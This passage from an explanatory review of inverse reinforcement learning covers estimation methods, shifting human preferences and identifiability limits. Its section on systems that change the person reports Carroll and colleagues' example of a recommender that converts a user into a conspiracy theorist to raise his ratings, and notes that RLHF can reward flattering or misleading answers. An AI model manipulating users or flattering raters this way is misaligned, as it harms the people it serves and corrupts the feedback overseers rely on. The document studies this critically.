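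The interpretation still matters to anyone who wants to help Ben. A reminder would help him if his evening off was a random mistake, but would only hinder him if he had a good reason that nobody recorded. Tran and colleagues likewise warn that different interpretations of the randomness imply different predictions about changed circumstances. We cannot determine which interpretation is right from the choice probabilities alone.

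The classic estimation method in economics is the nested fixed-point algorithm. It looks for the parameters θ that maximise the likelihood of the whole record,

L(θ) = Π_i Π_t π_θ(a_it | s_it) p_θ(s_it | s_i,t−1, a_i,t−1)

where i runs over people and t over time. The first factor is the probability of each choice and the second the probability of each change in circumstances. An outer loop tries different parameters, and for each trial an inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation. With the fast solution methods that economists prefer, the work in each inner step grows with the cube of the number of situations. A record that distinguishes ten levels each of sleep, money, workload, health, company and time of day has a million possible situations, so one step could take on the order of 10¹⁸ operations unless the problem has some structure to exploit.

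Two-step estimators, which the economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller introduced in 1993, avoid most of this work by estimating the choice probabilities directly from the data. Suppose the record shows that Ben studies on 95.3% of second evenings if he studied on the first, and on 26.9% if he did not. The logarithm of the odds of studying is the difference in worth between studying and resting, which is 3 in the first case and −1 in the second. In the second case he can no longer pass, so the −1 reflects only the cost of an evening's study. Subtracting it from 3 shows that passing is worth 4. Subtraction is enough here because the choice affects nothing later except the exam result. In general, the researcher also has to calculate the future feature totals that follow from each action, but can use the observed probabilities to do this once instead of repeating it for every trial set of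 weights.

This method is, however, sensitive to noise. Ben rests on the first evening before only about three exams in twenty, so a record of twenty exams would give about three observations for estimating the 26.9%. If he rested on all three second evenings, the estimated odds of studying would be zero and their logarithm would be negative infinity. Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira later proposed using the fitted model to improve the choice probabilities and then repeating the estimation. Rawat and Rust report that when this procedure converges, it gives the same estimate as maximising the likelihood of the choices with the nested algorithm, and takes less computation.

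Both approaches normally need the transition probabilities, which are hard to estimate for something as complicated as a person's day. Recent methods avoid needing them by using temporal-difference learning, a technique from reinforcement learning. It moves the estimated worth of a situation part of the way toward the reward received plus the estimated worth of the situation that actually came next. Karun Adusumilli and Dita Eckardt combine this technique with the two-step approach and add a correction for noise in the first step. Their estimator is less precise than maximum likelihood when the transitions follow a simple known formula, but they expect it to do better as the transitions become more complicated.

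Economists and machine-learning researchers call such methods model-free, but Rawat and Rust stress that they implicitly assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs about the consequences of their actions match what usually happens. If Ben wrongly thought one evening of study was enough to pass, the estimates would be wrong even with perfect data on what followed each evening.

### Other families of methods

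Maximum causal entropy IRL returns a single set of weights, even when there is little evidence. Bayesian IRL starts with a prior probability for every reward function and uses the record to update it. If the two explanations of Ben's behaviour were equally plausible beforehand, the three evenings would raise the probability that he was working for the exam to 85%. Someone who already thought it five times as likely that he enjoys studying would end up close to even odds. An assistant could use these probabilities to hold back or ask a question while it was uncertain which explanation was right.

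Computing the probabilities requires solving the decision problem for many candidate reward functions. Gleave and Toyer noted in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated Bayesian IRL only in fairly simple environments. The original version of Bayesian IRL also uses the ordinary Bellman equation, which allows for error in the present choice but assumes that all later choices are perfect. Under that assumption, Ben's probability of studying on evening 1 would be 0.881 instead of 0.850.

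Relative-entropy IRL avoids solving the decision problem. In *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011) start from a sample of trajectories produced by a baseline policy and look for a distribution that accounts for the person's behaviour while staying as close as possible to the baseline's. In effect, the method gives more weight to trajectories with a high total reward. For Ben, the baseline could be a coin toss each evening, which makes the four possible two-evening sequences equally likely. Under the weights −1 and 4, studying twice has a total reward of 2, either sequence with one evening of studying has −1, and resting twice has 0. After each sequence is multiplied by the exponential of its total, studying twice accounts for 81% of the weight, the same as under the soft Bellman equation.

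The sample has to contain sequences like the person's own, which is easy over two evenings but difficult over 30, when coin tosses would reproduce a given sequence about once in a billion attempts. A long record therefore needs a baseline that already resembles human life. Boularias and colleagues obtained good policies from a small number of demonstrations, but the tasks were simulated car racing, a grid world and a ball-in-a-cup game.

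Adversarial methods train two neural networks against each other. One produces behaviour, and the other learns to distinguish it from the behaviour in the record. Training ideally ends when the second network can do no better than chance. These methods work in very complicated situations and don't need a formula for the transitions, but the first network has to try out its behaviour somewhere. Researchers can let a simulated robot fall over thousands of times, but to apply these methods to Anna's record, they would need a simulator of her life.

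A network that has learned to recognise someone's behaviour has not necessarily learned their rewards, because behaviour also depends on the environment. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged ant. An ant trained by plain adversarial imitation failed completely. Adversarial IRL, which has a separate component for the effects of the environment, had learned a reward function that let the ant develop a new way of crawling. However, the proof that this separation works requires deterministic transitions and a reward that depends only on the situation. Studying itself lowers Ben's reward, so his reward also depends on his action, and the proof does not cover even his simple case.

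| Method | What the researcher must supply | Result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum causal entropy | Features and transition probabilities | One set of weights | Solving the soft Bellman equation in every round |
| Bayesian | A prior and transition probabilities | A probability for each reward function | Solving the decision problem for many reward functions |
| Relative entropy | Features and trajectories from a baseline policy | One set of weights | Very large samples if the baseline is unlike the person |
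| Adversarial | A place to try out behaviour | A policy and, in some versions, a reward function | Repeated training, which can be unstable |

### Planning a limited distance ahead

Some problems may be too large to solve even when the transitions are known. The Google Maps road network that Barnes and colleagues used has about 200 million situations. The standard maximum-entropy computation spreads information outwards from the destination by one road segment per round, so it needs many rounds to reach distant starting points. Dijkstra's algorithm is much faster, but it finds only the best route, and real drivers take many others.

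Their solution, receding horizon inverse planning, uses both. For each recorded trip it proceeds as follows:

1. Dijkstra's algorithm calculates the reward of the best route to the destination from every point.
2. Starting from these values, the soft Bellman equation runs for H rounds, which gives a policy that allows for imperfect choices.
3. The model follows this policy for H steps from each point on the driver's actual route, and then takes the best route for the rest of the way.
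4. The weights change according to the difference between the driver's road use and the model's.

The horizon H determines how much computation goes into modelling imperfect choices. For Ben on evening 1, a horizon of zero gives a probability of 1 that he studies. A horizon of one gives 0.881, the same as the original Bayesian method, because both treat his choice on evening 2 as perfect. A horizon of two gives the exact answer, 0.850. Barnes and colleagues show that, on the road network too, a horizon of one corresponds to Bayesian IRL and an unlimited horizon to maximum-entropy IRL.

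Using Dijkstra's algorithm for the distant part of a route, along with compressing the map and dividing it into regions, made it possible to learn driving preferences worldwide. This shortcut depends on being able to find the best continuation with little computation, which is possible on roads because every turn leads to a known place and each trip has a destination. A day has several goals, and its activities vary in length and draw on the same limited time and money, so Dijkstra's algorithm can't simply be used for the later part of a day's plan.

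### From weights to named values

These methods produce weights for features such as minutes, litres of fuel and evenings of study. To conclude that someone values efficiency or sustainability, we also need to know what those words mean in terms of the features. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In their framework, an alignment function measures how far a trajectory promotes a given value, and the alignment functions for all the relevant values make up the value grounding. A person's value system is their ranking of trajectories based on that grounding, and the framework represents this ranking as a weighted sum of the alignments.

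In their example, a driver chooses between two routes. A short trip through the city scores −1.8 on efficiency, measured by time, and −2.0 on sustainability, measured by fuel. The motorway takes longer and scores −2.1 on efficiency, but it uses less fuel and scores −1.2 on sustainability. If efficiency has a weight of 2 and sustainability a weight of 1, the city route totals −5.6 and the motorway −5.4, so the driver takes the slower route even though efficiency has the larger weight. From this trip alone, an observer could conclude only that efficiency weighs less than about 2.7 times as much as sustainability. Trips with other trade-offs would narrow the range.

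The method learns the grounding and the weights from different data. For the grounding, people compare pairs of trajectories and say how much better one of them serves a particular value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prefer comparisons because behaviour mostly reveals the best option. If someone always picks A over B and C, we do not learn how B compares with C. Maximum-entropy IRL then learns each person's weights from their behaviour. We could therefore use a behavioural record to learn how much sustainability matters to a driver, but the meaning of "sustainability" would still come from comparisons made at a single point in time. The framework also assumes that everyone in the society understands the values in roughly the same way.

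Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method only in simulations. In one, firefighters balanced professionalism against proximity, defined as saving as many lives as possible even at great risk. The method recovered their weights to within about 0.002. In the other, drivers on a simplified part of Shanghai's road network weighed sustainability, comfort and efficiency. One type of driver had weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67, but the method inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. The inferred weights still reproduced the driver's routes exactly and ranked 95% of randomly chosen pairs of routes correctly. The method inferred the wrong weights because faster roads also tended to save fuel, so different weights could produce the same routes.

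Recording more driving on the same roads would not have helped, because the simulation already gave the algorithm the exact frequency of every choice under each driver's policy, as an endless record would. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to groups of people with similar value systems. It uses comparisons throughout, and its tests also used synthetic problems.

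## How do the methods handle people who learn and change?

Standard IRL assumes that a person has one reward function and follows one policy throughout the recording. This is a harmless simplification for a week of Anna's afternoons, but over two years she may change jobs, read about sleep, pick up and lose routines, and come to care about different things. The assumption is therefore least plausible for long records, which should reveal the most about her.

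### Four causes of one change

Suppose again that Anna buys a €2 coffee on 73% of afternoons, with the coffee worth three points to her and each euro one. The next year she buys on only 27%, so the advantage of buying has fallen from 1 to −1. Any of four things could have happened:

| Cause | What happened | Advantage of buying in year two | What would support this explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
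| New knowledge | She finds out that coffee spoils her sleep, which costs her two points | 3 − 2 − 2 = −1 | She buys decaf once the café sells it |
| New circumstances | The price rises to €4 | 3 − 4 = −1 | The café's price list |
| Habit | Two of the three points came from habit, and a month abroad broke it | 1 − 2 = −1 | A week of free coffee starts her off again |
| Changed values | She comes to care more about saving, so each euro counts for two points | 3 − 4 = −1 | She also spends less on lunch and clothes |

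A single reward function fitted to both years would put the advantage at about zero, which is wrong on all 730 days. But her values changed only in the last case. For the price and the habit, researchers can keep the reward function fixed and add each day's price and her recent coffees to the description of her situation, much as Heckman did with women's past work. For new knowledge, they need to model what she believed and when. A method that lets the reward function vary over time can fit all four cases equally well, but the fitted reward will change in every one of them.

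The extra freedom also makes degeneracy worse. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that when rewards can vary, the ambiguity can arise again at every time step. It addresses this by assuming that the reward function switches rarely, or that all its versions share a small set of features.

### How much of the past to use

The simplest response to change is to cut the record into windows and fit each one separately. Short windows give noisy estimates and long ones blur the change. Suppose Anna's advantage from buying falls steadily from +1 to −1 over a year, and an observer wants to know its value at the end of the year. If each day's choice is independent of the last, the errors are roughly as follows:

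| Days used | Error from noise | Error from outdated days | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 7 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.85 |
| Last 30 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Last 90 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| All 365 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

The best choice is a window of about two months, which still leaves a typical error of about a third of a point. Here the observer is estimating only a single number, and a reward function with many features needs more data. If Anna had changed overnight, the observer should use every day since the change and none before it, but would first have to work out when the change happened.

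### Rewards that drift

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, replace the windows with a reward function that changes gradually. The reward of situation s at time t is

r_t(s) = α₁,t u₁(s) + … + α_K,t u_K(s)

Each u_k is a "goal map", which assigns a fixed reward to every location, and α_k,t is the weight of that map at time t. Each weight equals its previous value plus a random step of typical size σ. A small σ acts much like a long window, and a large σ acts much like a short one. In a maze with 127 locations and 20 time steps, a separate reward for every location and time would require 2,540 numbers, whereas two goal maps and their weights require 294.

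The data came from mice that explored such a maze in the dark for seven hours. Ten were short of water and could drink from a port at one of the dead ends, and ten others had plenty of water elsewhere. From 200 trips by the thirsty mice, dynamic IRL recovered one map with a high reward at the water port and another with a high reward at home. The weight on the water map started high and fell, and after about six seconds home was more rewarding than the water port. For the other mice, it recovered a "home" map and an "explore" map that rewarded many places in the maze but not home. Dynamic IRL predicted new trips much better than methods with a fixed reward function.

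This model measures time from the start of each trip. All trips share the same weights, so the method describes how a typical short trip unfolds rather than how a mouse changed over the night. It also needed more than a hundred trips, which Ashwood and colleagues had selected for their similarity, and few parts of a person's life repeat that closely.

### Rewards that switch

Goals may also change abruptly. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, assume that an animal has one of a few intentions at any moment, each with its own reward function, and switches between them with fixed probabilities. Their algorithm estimates which intention was probably active at each moment, fits each reward function to the moments when its intention was probably active, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.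 It predicted the behaviour of the mice in the maze better than dynamic IRL did, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that intentions change in steps. However, in their simulations it also did better when both methods assumed a single, unchanging intention. They think this is because it computes rewards more exactly. Switching may therefore explain only part of its advantage on the mouse data.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents SWIRL, a method that also takes account of history. The chance of a switch depends on where the animal is, and the reward can depend on its previous location as well as its present one. This allowed Ke and colleagues to use much less selective data from the same maze: 238 stretches of 500 time points from the ten thirsty mice. Without information about where the water or the exit was, SWIRL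 found three hidden modes that match seeking water, going home and exploring. Periods in the water mode usually ended at the water port.

In the explore mode, arriving at the port had a reward of 0.7. For a mouse already there, leaving had a reward of 1.0 and staying only 0.4. The port gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so it made sense to leave after a drink. That limit comes from the maze, not from what mice want. If the description of the situation had included the time since the last drink, a constant reward for water might have explained the same behaviour. This is the same problem as in the example of Anna and the price of coffee, except that here the experimenters controlled the animal's circumstances.

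Ke and colleagues also applied SWIRL to mice wandering around an empty arena, where no experimenter had set a goal. The data were 159 sequences of 300 behaviours such as sniffing, grooming and pausing. The researchers compared the inferred rewards with recordings of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward learning. The correlations were 0.40 and 0.48 in two of the five modes but between 0.04 and 0.27 in the others, which is weak independent support for the inferred rewards. On these data, the version whose rewards depended on previous behaviour made worse predictions than the version without that dependence.

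Thirst and tiredness build up over time, and a model that uses only the last one or two steps can't represent them well. Using more steps takes much more computation, because two steps in a maze of 127 places already give 16,129 combinations. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) uses a small neural network that carries a summary of the past forward and estimates the current intention from it. On the maze data, the method's average log-likelihood for new behaviour was −0.65 per move, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL, so it gave the mouse's actual move a probability of about 52% on average instead of 48%. It found the same three intentions as SWIRL.

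These methods can therefore divide hours of behaviour into periods with different goals. But a mouse that drinks and then goes home has not changed its values, and neither has Anna when she stops working and has dinner. To find a lasting change, researchers would have to follow the modes over months and see whether their rewards shifted, or whether the person spent more time in one mode and less in another. They would also have to choose the number of modes and name them. Seven hours of maze data cannot show whether this would work for changes that take years.

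### Inferring preferences from a learner

Ashwood and colleagues selected similar trips, which excluded roughly the first 25 by each mouse. This suited them because they were not studying learning. Early mistakes can be good evidence if the observer knows that the animal or person is still learning, but they mislead an observer who takes them for considered choices.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, analyse a learner whose reward function is fixed and whose knowledge improves. The learner finds out the reward of each action by taking it, but the observer sees only the actions. In the simplest case, the learner faces the same choice again and again, as Anna might with the drinks in a new office. Her regret after T days is the reward she has missed by not having the best drink every day:

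Regret(T) = Σ_t [ R(best drink) − R(drink on day t) ]

A "no-regret" learner is one whose average regret per day shrinks towards zero. If Anna learns this way, an observer can identify a good action by guessing each day that the drink she chose the day before is the best. These guesses are her own choices delayed by a day, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, their total regret is at most one point higher than hers. With many situations, the observer guesses the last action she took in the same situation, which adds at most one point of regret per situation.

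The rest of the reward function may remain hidden. Suppose there are three drinks and Anna has espresso every day from the start. She has no regret if espresso is worth 1 and the others 0, but she also has none if all three are worth a third. Because her behaviour is the same in both cases, any estimate of the rewards will be wrong by at least a third of a point for some drink in one of them, however long the record. Nor can the observer tell whether she would mind if the espresso machine broke. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove in this way that no algorithm can guarantee to recover the full reward function of every no-regret learner. The result is a worst case, and Anna hardly learns at all in this example. A learner who tried everything first might reveal much more, but low regret alone doesn't ensure that she will.

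The observer can learn more if the learner comes to choose Boltzmann-rationally, because she then keeps taking every action now and then. The observer counts how often she has taken each action and converts the logarithms of the frequencies into rewards. Suppose espresso, tea and water are worth 2, 1 and 0, but Anna chooses at random for the first 30 days, before she knows this. After 90 days, the frequencies would typically put espresso 0.70 points above tea and tea 0.47 above water, although both gaps are really one point. After a year, the estimated gaps would be 0.93 and 0.83.

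Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error shrinks towards zero as long as the learner's does. If the learner's total error grows in proportion to √T, the observer's grows at most in proportion to √(T log T). The observer must know how rational she is and fix the sum of the rewards, since adding a constant to all of them would not change her choices. The guarantee starts only when she has tried every action, and it is weak for rare actions. An action she takes on one day in a hundred multiplies the bound on the observer's error by about 100. When there are many situations, the method recovers the long-run value of each action, and errors in situations she seldom visits count for less.

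They leave two conjectures open. The first is that, for a repeated choice among n actions, an observer can predict a Boltzmann learner's eventual choice probabilities with a total error that grows no faster than β√(nT), where β is the learner's rationality. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The second conjecture extends this bound to many situations, with a factor polynomial in the number of situations and actions. Unlike the proved bound, neither conjectured bound includes a penalty for rare actions.

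The averaging works because Anna's tastes stay fixed, so a year of informed choices gradually outweighs a month of uninformed ones. If her tastes were drifting, most of that year's data would be out of date. An observer who sees her behaviour change has to determine whether she is learning or her tastes are changing before deciding how much of the record to use.

*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) uses simulations to show that a learner can even reveal more than an expert. In its simplest example, one button usually produces an apple and the other a banana. If each button instead gives either fruit half the time, an expert knows this and presses at random, which reveals nothing. A beginner who gets an apple will tend to press the same button again if she likes apples and try the other if she doesn't. If the fruit she likes is worth 1 and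 the other −1, and her rationality parameter is 1, she repeats the press with probability 0.73 if she likes apples and 0.27 if she doesn't. One repeated press therefore gives odds of 2.7 to 1 that she likes apples.

Giles and Chan found the same effect in larger simulations. In small randomly generated environments, each attempt by a learner was less informative than an expert's, but the learner's attempts revealed more in total. An expert keeps demonstrating nearly the same behaviour, while a learner reacts to many different outcomes. In a grid world with 25 possible reward functions, learners were more informative than experts when choices were noisy, but less informative when choices were not.

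This advantage depends on the observer knowing that the person is learning. When the observer in the grid world took a learner for an expert, the probability it assigned to the true reward function had barely risen from its initial 4% after 181 attempts. Getting the learning rule somewhat wrong did much less harm. However, the learners were all simulated, and the observer knew where the learning started and which outcomes the learner had seen. For Anna, an observer would need to know what she had tried before the record began. Giles and Chan's results suggest that the first weeks in a new job or city could be among the most valuable parts of a record, if researchers can find a realistic model of how people learn.

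### When the system changes the person

An assistant that acts on what it infers, rather than only observing, can also change the person. Even perfect inference then doesn't settle which values it should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this with a Markov decision process in which the reward function R_θ depends on the person's "cognitive state" θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can affect how θ develops.

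In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. With his original preferences, he rates this at −100. Once it has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he rates each further showing at +100. A system that maximises the sum of his ratings as he gives them will convert him, because the total is positive from the third showing on. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it would not make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will encourage him, and he will come to hate his life as a poet.

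Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of which values should count:

| Values to serve | Reason | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Those held at each moment | The person living through a moment should judge it | The system gains by making people easier to please, as with Bob |
| Those held at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Earlier objections count for nothing, so successful manipulation looks like good service |
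| Those held at the start | Changing the person's mind seems to gain nothing | It can lock in early views, or make someone miserable, as with Derek |
| Those the person would have had without the system | People can still develop naturally | It gives up on helping them develop better, and does not prevent all harmful influence |
| Those held at each moment, provided the system does not alter how they develop | This rules out influence | The system may be able to do little or nothing |
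| Those held now, looking only one step ahead | A system that ignores the future cannot plan to manipulate | Some manipulation, such as clickbait, pays off at once, and the system is less capable |
| One privileged set, such as the person's values after correcting for biases | The right values avoid the other problems | Someone has to choose the set, and serving it may still lead the person away from it |
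| All of them, acting only if every version of the person finds the result at least as good as inaction | No version of the person loses | Inaction may be the only option left |

Some existing systems resemble the first two answers. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time serve the values the user holds at each moment. RLHF is closer to serving the values held at the end, because labellers judge a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

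The endorsed values that alignment researchers usually hope for would be a privileged set. Choosing them settles the matter only if we can say which influences count as informed reflection and which as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues point out that the ratings in Bob's example don't show which kind of influence occurred. The ratings could be identical if the system were giving piano lessons to a child who hated them at first and later loved them, and many people would approve of that influence.

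These objections don't come from a lack of data, since Carroll and colleagues assume that the system already knows every possible reward function and how its actions affect them. They conclude that designers must either accept very cautious systems or make contestable judgements about which influences are acceptable. A long record could help with the answers that depend on what a person's life would have been like without the system. If Anna's record began years before she got an assistant, it would show how her preferences had been developing until then. But the longer she used the assistant, the less those early years could show about how she would have turned out without it.

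## Would a complete record determine a person's values?

If a recording of Anna ran forever, missed nothing, and captured every situation again and again, an observer could work out, without sampling error, how often she takes each action in each situation and how likely that action is to lead to each new situation. Whether even this record would single out one reward function is a question of identifiability, and the answer depends on how much the observer already knows about how Anna turns rewards into actions.

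### Different rewards, same behaviour

In the most favourable case, Anna is Boltzmann-rational with a rationality of 1, her tastes never change, and the observer knows all this and her discount factor of 0.9. As before, a coffee is worth 1 point to her, a tired day is worth −3, and coffee raises the chance of a tired day tomorrow from 0.2 to 0.6. After discounting, the added risk gives an expected loss of 1.08 points. Drinking coffee is therefore worth 0.08 points less to her than not drinking it, so she drinks it on 48% of afternoons.

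Now choose any number h(s) for each situation and change her rewards as follows:

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

Researchers call this potential shaping. Suppose h is −3 for a tired day and 0 for a rested one. When Anna decides about the coffee, the change subtracts reward in advance for a likely tired day, then adds 3 points back on the day itself. These adjustments cancel out over time, so from any starting point the expected total of every plan shifts by the same amount, and her behaviour stays the same.

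| h for a tired day | Extra reward for having coffee | Extra reward for being tired | Afternoons with coffee | Afternoons with coffee if the office switches to decaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (her real rewards) | 1 | −3 | 48% | 73% |
| −3 | −0.08 | 0 | 48% | 48% |
| 2 | 1.72 | −5 | 48% | 85% |

The second row describes someone who slightly dislikes coffee and does not mind being tired. No recording made in the present office could distinguish her from the real Anna. This does little harm as long as the office stays the same, because going without coffee is the best policy in all three rows. But if the office switched to a decaf that tastes the same and has no effect on sleep, the three reward functions would give different predictions. Rawat and Rust warn that this happens in general when transition probabilities change.

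Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that potential shaping generates exactly the reward functions that fit a Boltzmann-rational person's policy. They explain that with n situations and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find, but the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each situation must add up to 1. This leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each situation. A more detailed record distinguishes more situations, so it leaves more numbers undetermined.

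One member of this family is always available:

r(s, a) = log π(a | s)

For Anna, this gives coffee a reward of −0.734 and no coffee −0.654. The exponentials of these rewards add to 1, so the soft Bellman equation gives every situation a worth of zero. The future then makes no difference to her, and she chooses each action with exactly the probability in the record. The same construction works for any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, so the record of any such policy fits a person who has no goals and merely likes doing what they do, as often as they do it.

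This weakens the earlier conclusion about Ben, the student. His evening off after the exam was good evidence that he had been working for the exam, but only because the rival hypothesis gave studying the same reward every evening. If that reward could vary, so that he enjoyed studying before exams and resting after them, the rival would fit just as well, and no number of exams would distinguish the two hypotheses. IRL methods usually avoid this by describing rewards with a few features. Part of what seems to be learned from the data then comes from the restriction to those features.

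### Patience and beliefs

So far the observer has known Anna's discount factor. Cao and colleagues' result holds for every discount factor that is at least 0 and below 1, so for each degree of patience there are rewards that reproduce the record. If β is 0.5 and a coffee is worth 0.52 points, Anna again drinks coffee on 48% of afternoons. Rawat and Rust list the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002) among those who showed that an observer cannot infer rewards, beliefs and discounting together from behaviour without further assumptions.

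Suitable assumptions about rewards can make the discount factor identifiable. For example, Anna might equally enjoy three kinds of coffee, of which one is harmless, one makes a tired day more likely tomorrow, and one makes a tired day more likely the day after that. She would drink them on 73%, 48% and 51% of afternoons, respectively. The next-day harm reduces the advantage of coffee by 1.08 points and the later harm reduces it by 0.972. Dividing the second reduction by the first gives her discount factor, 0.9. This calculation assumes that she likes all three equally, which the record cannot confirm.

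It also assumes exponential discounting, in which each extra day of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor. Research in psychology and economics suggests that people are closer to hyperbolic discounting, in which the first days of delay shrink a reward proportionally more than later ones. Suppose Anna gives a reward t days away a weight of 1/(1 + t). Offered 2 points today or 3 tomorrow, she takes the 2, because tomorrow's 3 are worth only 1.5 to her today. If both rewards are ten days further off, she prefers to wait for the 3 points, but she changes her mind once the ten days have passed.

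The ambiguity is more serious for such people. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that IRL generally cannot learn enough about such a person's reward function to identify the best policy. Under exponential discounting, by contrast, potential shaping does not change the best policy in the present office.

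Beliefs raise the same difficulty, since Anna may be wrong about what coffee does to her sleep. In most of life, neither a person's goal nor their beliefs are obvious, but Rawat and Rust describe a case where the goal was clear. Professional tennis players want to win the game they are serving in, so economists could take the reward as given and infer what servers believed about the effects of serving in different directions.

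### What would settle the rewards

One remedy is to know the reward for one action in every situation. This supplies exactly the n missing numbers, and the policy then determines the other rewards. If the observer knows that going without coffee is worth 0 to Anna when she is rested and −3 when she is tired, the observer can infer from the record that coffee adds 1 point.

A wrong assumption leads to a wrong answer, and the fit to the data doesn't reveal the error. Suppose an economist assumes that going without coffee is worth 0 whether or not Anna is tired. The estimates then match the second row of the table, fit her behaviour perfectly and predict no change when the decaf arrives. The assumption is more plausible when people can leave the activity being modelled. Rawat and Rust discuss a model of people reading serialised fiction, in which a reader who gives up a story gets no further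 reward from it, good or bad. A person whose whole life is being recorded has no comparable way to leave.

Some predictions do not need this extra knowledge. If the office offered Anna a reward worth 1 point to her for drinking coffee, all three rows of the table would predict that she drinks coffee on 72% of afternoons. The reward adds to the advantage of coffee without changing what coffee does to her sleep.

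The other remedy is to observe the same person in different circumstances. Cao and colleagues prove that observing behaviour under two sets of transition probabilities, or two discount factors, can be enough to identify the reward function up to a constant. The decaf provides such a comparison because only the immediate reward affects the choice to drink it. The person drinks it on 73% of afternoons, which implies that drinking coffee is worth 1 point. The earlier rate of 48% then implies that a tired day is worth −3 points.

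Not every change in circumstances helps. Suppose Anna moves to a noisy street, which raises the chance of a tired day by 0.1 whether or not she drinks coffee. Her choices and the table stay the same, because coffee still raises the risk by 0.4. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the general reason. If shaping in the old circumstances and some other shaping in the new ones alter the rewards in the same way, the original and altered rewards both fit the choices in both periods.

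Small changes help in theory but may be useless in practice. Suppose the new coffee is slightly milder and leads to a tired day with probability 0.55 instead of 0.6. Even with a year of independent choices under each coffee, the estimated penalty for a tired day would have a standard error of about 3.3 points, more than the penalty itself. With the decaf, the standard error would be about 0.4 points. Cao and colleagues make the same point in terms of linear equations. When the equations are nearly identical, small errors in the data produce large errors in the solution.

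An experimenter with complete control could arrange much better comparisons. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a procedure for a perfectly rational person whose policy the experimenter can see in full:

1. Put the situations in pairs and let the person either stay in one or move to the other. Each choice shows which of the two they like at least as much, so repeating this finds the best situation, and a similar series finds the worst.
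2. For each remaining situation, let the person choose between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst. Adjust the odds until the two are about equally attractive.

Many of these tests can run in the same experiment, so about 27 experiments would measure the reward of each of 1,000 situations to within a hundredth of the range. The zero point and the unit stay arbitrary, but this matters no more than whether we count money in dollars or cents. Amin and Singh call it unrealistic to suppose that anyone could rearrange a person's environment so freely.

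They therefore also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a maze of 100 squares, each with a reward from 0 to 10. With a single maze, the largest error in any square's estimated reward averaged more than 5 points, even in the best of many attempts. An agent that always heads for square X may also like square Y, but the experimenter can see this only when a wall makes X hard to reach.

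Anna's life may contain few such walls. If she spends two years in one flat and one office, with the same coffee having the same effect on her sleep, every row of the table will still fit her behaviour, just as both explanations did when her coffee always cost €2. Deadlines provide some variation. On her last afternoon before a holiday, when being tired tomorrow would not matter, her choice depends only on how much she likes coffee. Cao and colleagues show that behaviour up to a known end point can identify an unchanging reward function if the observer knows what each final situation is worth and the person's actions can lead to varied enough sequences of situations.

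Larger changes, such as a new job, an illness or a child, would provide more, but the theorems require the reward function to stay the same across the change. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the condition for two experts who share a reward function. In a record of one life, the two experts would be Anna before the change and Anna after it, and becoming a parent may well alter what she wants.

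### When the observer does not know how she decides

All these remedies assume that the observer has the right behavioural model. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy and has to split it into a reward function and a planner.

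Suppose that Anna always has coffee when she is tired and never when she is rested. At least five explanations fit perfectly:

| How she decides | What she wants |
|---|---|
| Fairly sensibly, with some human biases | Something recognisable, such as to feel less tired |
| She would do the same whatever she wanted | Nothing, since every outcome is worth zero |
| She takes whatever gives the most reward at once | To do exactly what she does, which earns 1 point each time |
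| She takes whatever gives the least reward at once | To avoid exactly what she does, which costs 1 point each time |
| She gets everything backwards, as reliably as the sensible planner gets it right | The opposite of what the sensible explanation says |

In fact, any reward function at all fits, because we can always combine it with a planner that ignores rewards and outputs Anna's policy.

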